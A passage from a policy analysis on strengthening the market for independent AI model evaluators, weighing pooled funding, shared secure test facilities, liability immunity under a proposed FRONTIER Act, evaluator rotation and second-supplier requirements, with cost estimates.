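### Paying evaluators from a common pool

Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge and give them a steady income for hiring. Developers, governments or both would pay into a fund, and someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator. Anthropic favours this approach, as does Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, who told Jefferson Public Radio that direct payment risks repeating the mistakes of bond rating. In the Gujarat trial, payment from a central pool was one of several changes that together made auditors more honest.

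The cost would be small for the largest developers. By the calculation above, eleven teams of six would be enough for the Massachusetts bill. If each person cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, those teams would cost about $26 million a year. Split among eight developers, that is $3.3 million each, or about 0.1% of the annual AI spending of a company that barely reaches the FRONTIER Act's top category.

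A pooled fund that pays evaluators could become their dominant customer. Evaluators might then avoid offending the fund's managers, and one budget cut could weaken every evaluator. Long grants and more than one fund would reduce these risks. A law would still have to require developers to give these evaluators access.

### Shared secure test facilities

A new evaluator with good staff may lack a closed network that developers trust. A government institute or nonprofit could run a secure facility where approved evaluators test models under supervision, using their own tasks. Developers would check the facility's security once instead of approving each evaluator's premises.

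The facility would need secure premises, substantial computing power and permanent staff to check isolation and watch the runs. These staff would come from the same small group of specialists that evaluators are trying to hire.

A single national centre could repeat the Irregular failure on a larger scale, because one wrong setting could affect every evaluator and developer that used it. Two smaller facilities, built and checked by different teams, would cost more but would be less likely to fail together. Evaluators should also keep their own scoring software, so that sharing a facility does not lead them to use the same method.

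### Legal protection for testers

Fear of lawsuits can keep evaluators out of the market, because a small nonprofit could not pay damages for a disaster involving a model it had approved. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims arising from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

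Under this protection, an IVO that was careless, but not wilfully so, would owe victims nothing and would have less reason to be thorough. The threat of losing its licence might restore some of that incentive. Brundage and colleagues prefer a narrower protection, meant to avoid a gap in liability, that would cover only testers who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

The immunity also has gaps for evaluators. It would probably not have covered Irregular's failures, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Subcontractors would take on an IVO's duties, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. A specialist subcontractor could therefore run the most dangerous tests with less protection than the IVO that hired it.

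### Rotation

A rotation rule would require developers to change evaluators after a fixed period. Incumbents would have less reason to please a client they were going to lose anyway, and newcomers would get a chance to build a record. EU law already requires most listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, though member states may allow longer if the company invites new bids or appoints joint auditors. In the US, a company can keep the same audit firm, but the firm must change the partner who leads the audit every five years.

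Changing evaluators takes time because the new one has to pass security checks and learn the developer's systems. Its results may also be hard to compare with earlier ones. In cyber testing, which has few candidates, compulsory rotation could replace the best evaluator with a much weaker one, or make two evaluators swap clients. The American approach of changing the lead but keeping the team is more practical for now, because a new lead can question old assumptions without the developer losing the team's experience, but it would not help new evaluators enter the market.

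### A second supplier for critical tests

Requiring a second supplier is the most direct way to reduce dependence on one evaluator. It would give a newcomer paid work and a track record of evaluating unreleased models, and it would keep a substitute ready. France requires companies that publish group accounts to appoint two auditors, and in 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed joint audits to help smaller firms gain experience auditing large companies. The AI researchers who signed the September open letter likewise asked developers to give several evaluators the same access as their own safety staff.

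Duplicating every test would take up a lot of scarce staff time. Suppose eight developers each release four major models a year, and each cyber test takes a team of four people three weeks. The 32 tests would take 96 team-weeks, or about two teams working 48 weeks a year. A second supplier would need two more teams to repeat everything, but only half a team, plus setup time, to repeat a quarter of the tasks. With the smaller share, it would still have current access and recent practice if it had to take over.

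A developer required to hire a second evaluator might choose a cheap one that copies the first one's methods. The rule should therefore require the second evaluator to build at least some of its tests separately and to publish any disagreement with the first. A second evaluator would also add a security risk. For the most dangerous models, it may be safer for the second evaluator to work in the developer's own secure environment, if someone independent of both has checked that the environment is isolated.

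The FRONTIER Act includes part of such a rule. It would let officials order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but it wouldn't require a different IVO to do the assessment. Officials could use this power first for cyber tests, then for other domains as more teams qualify.
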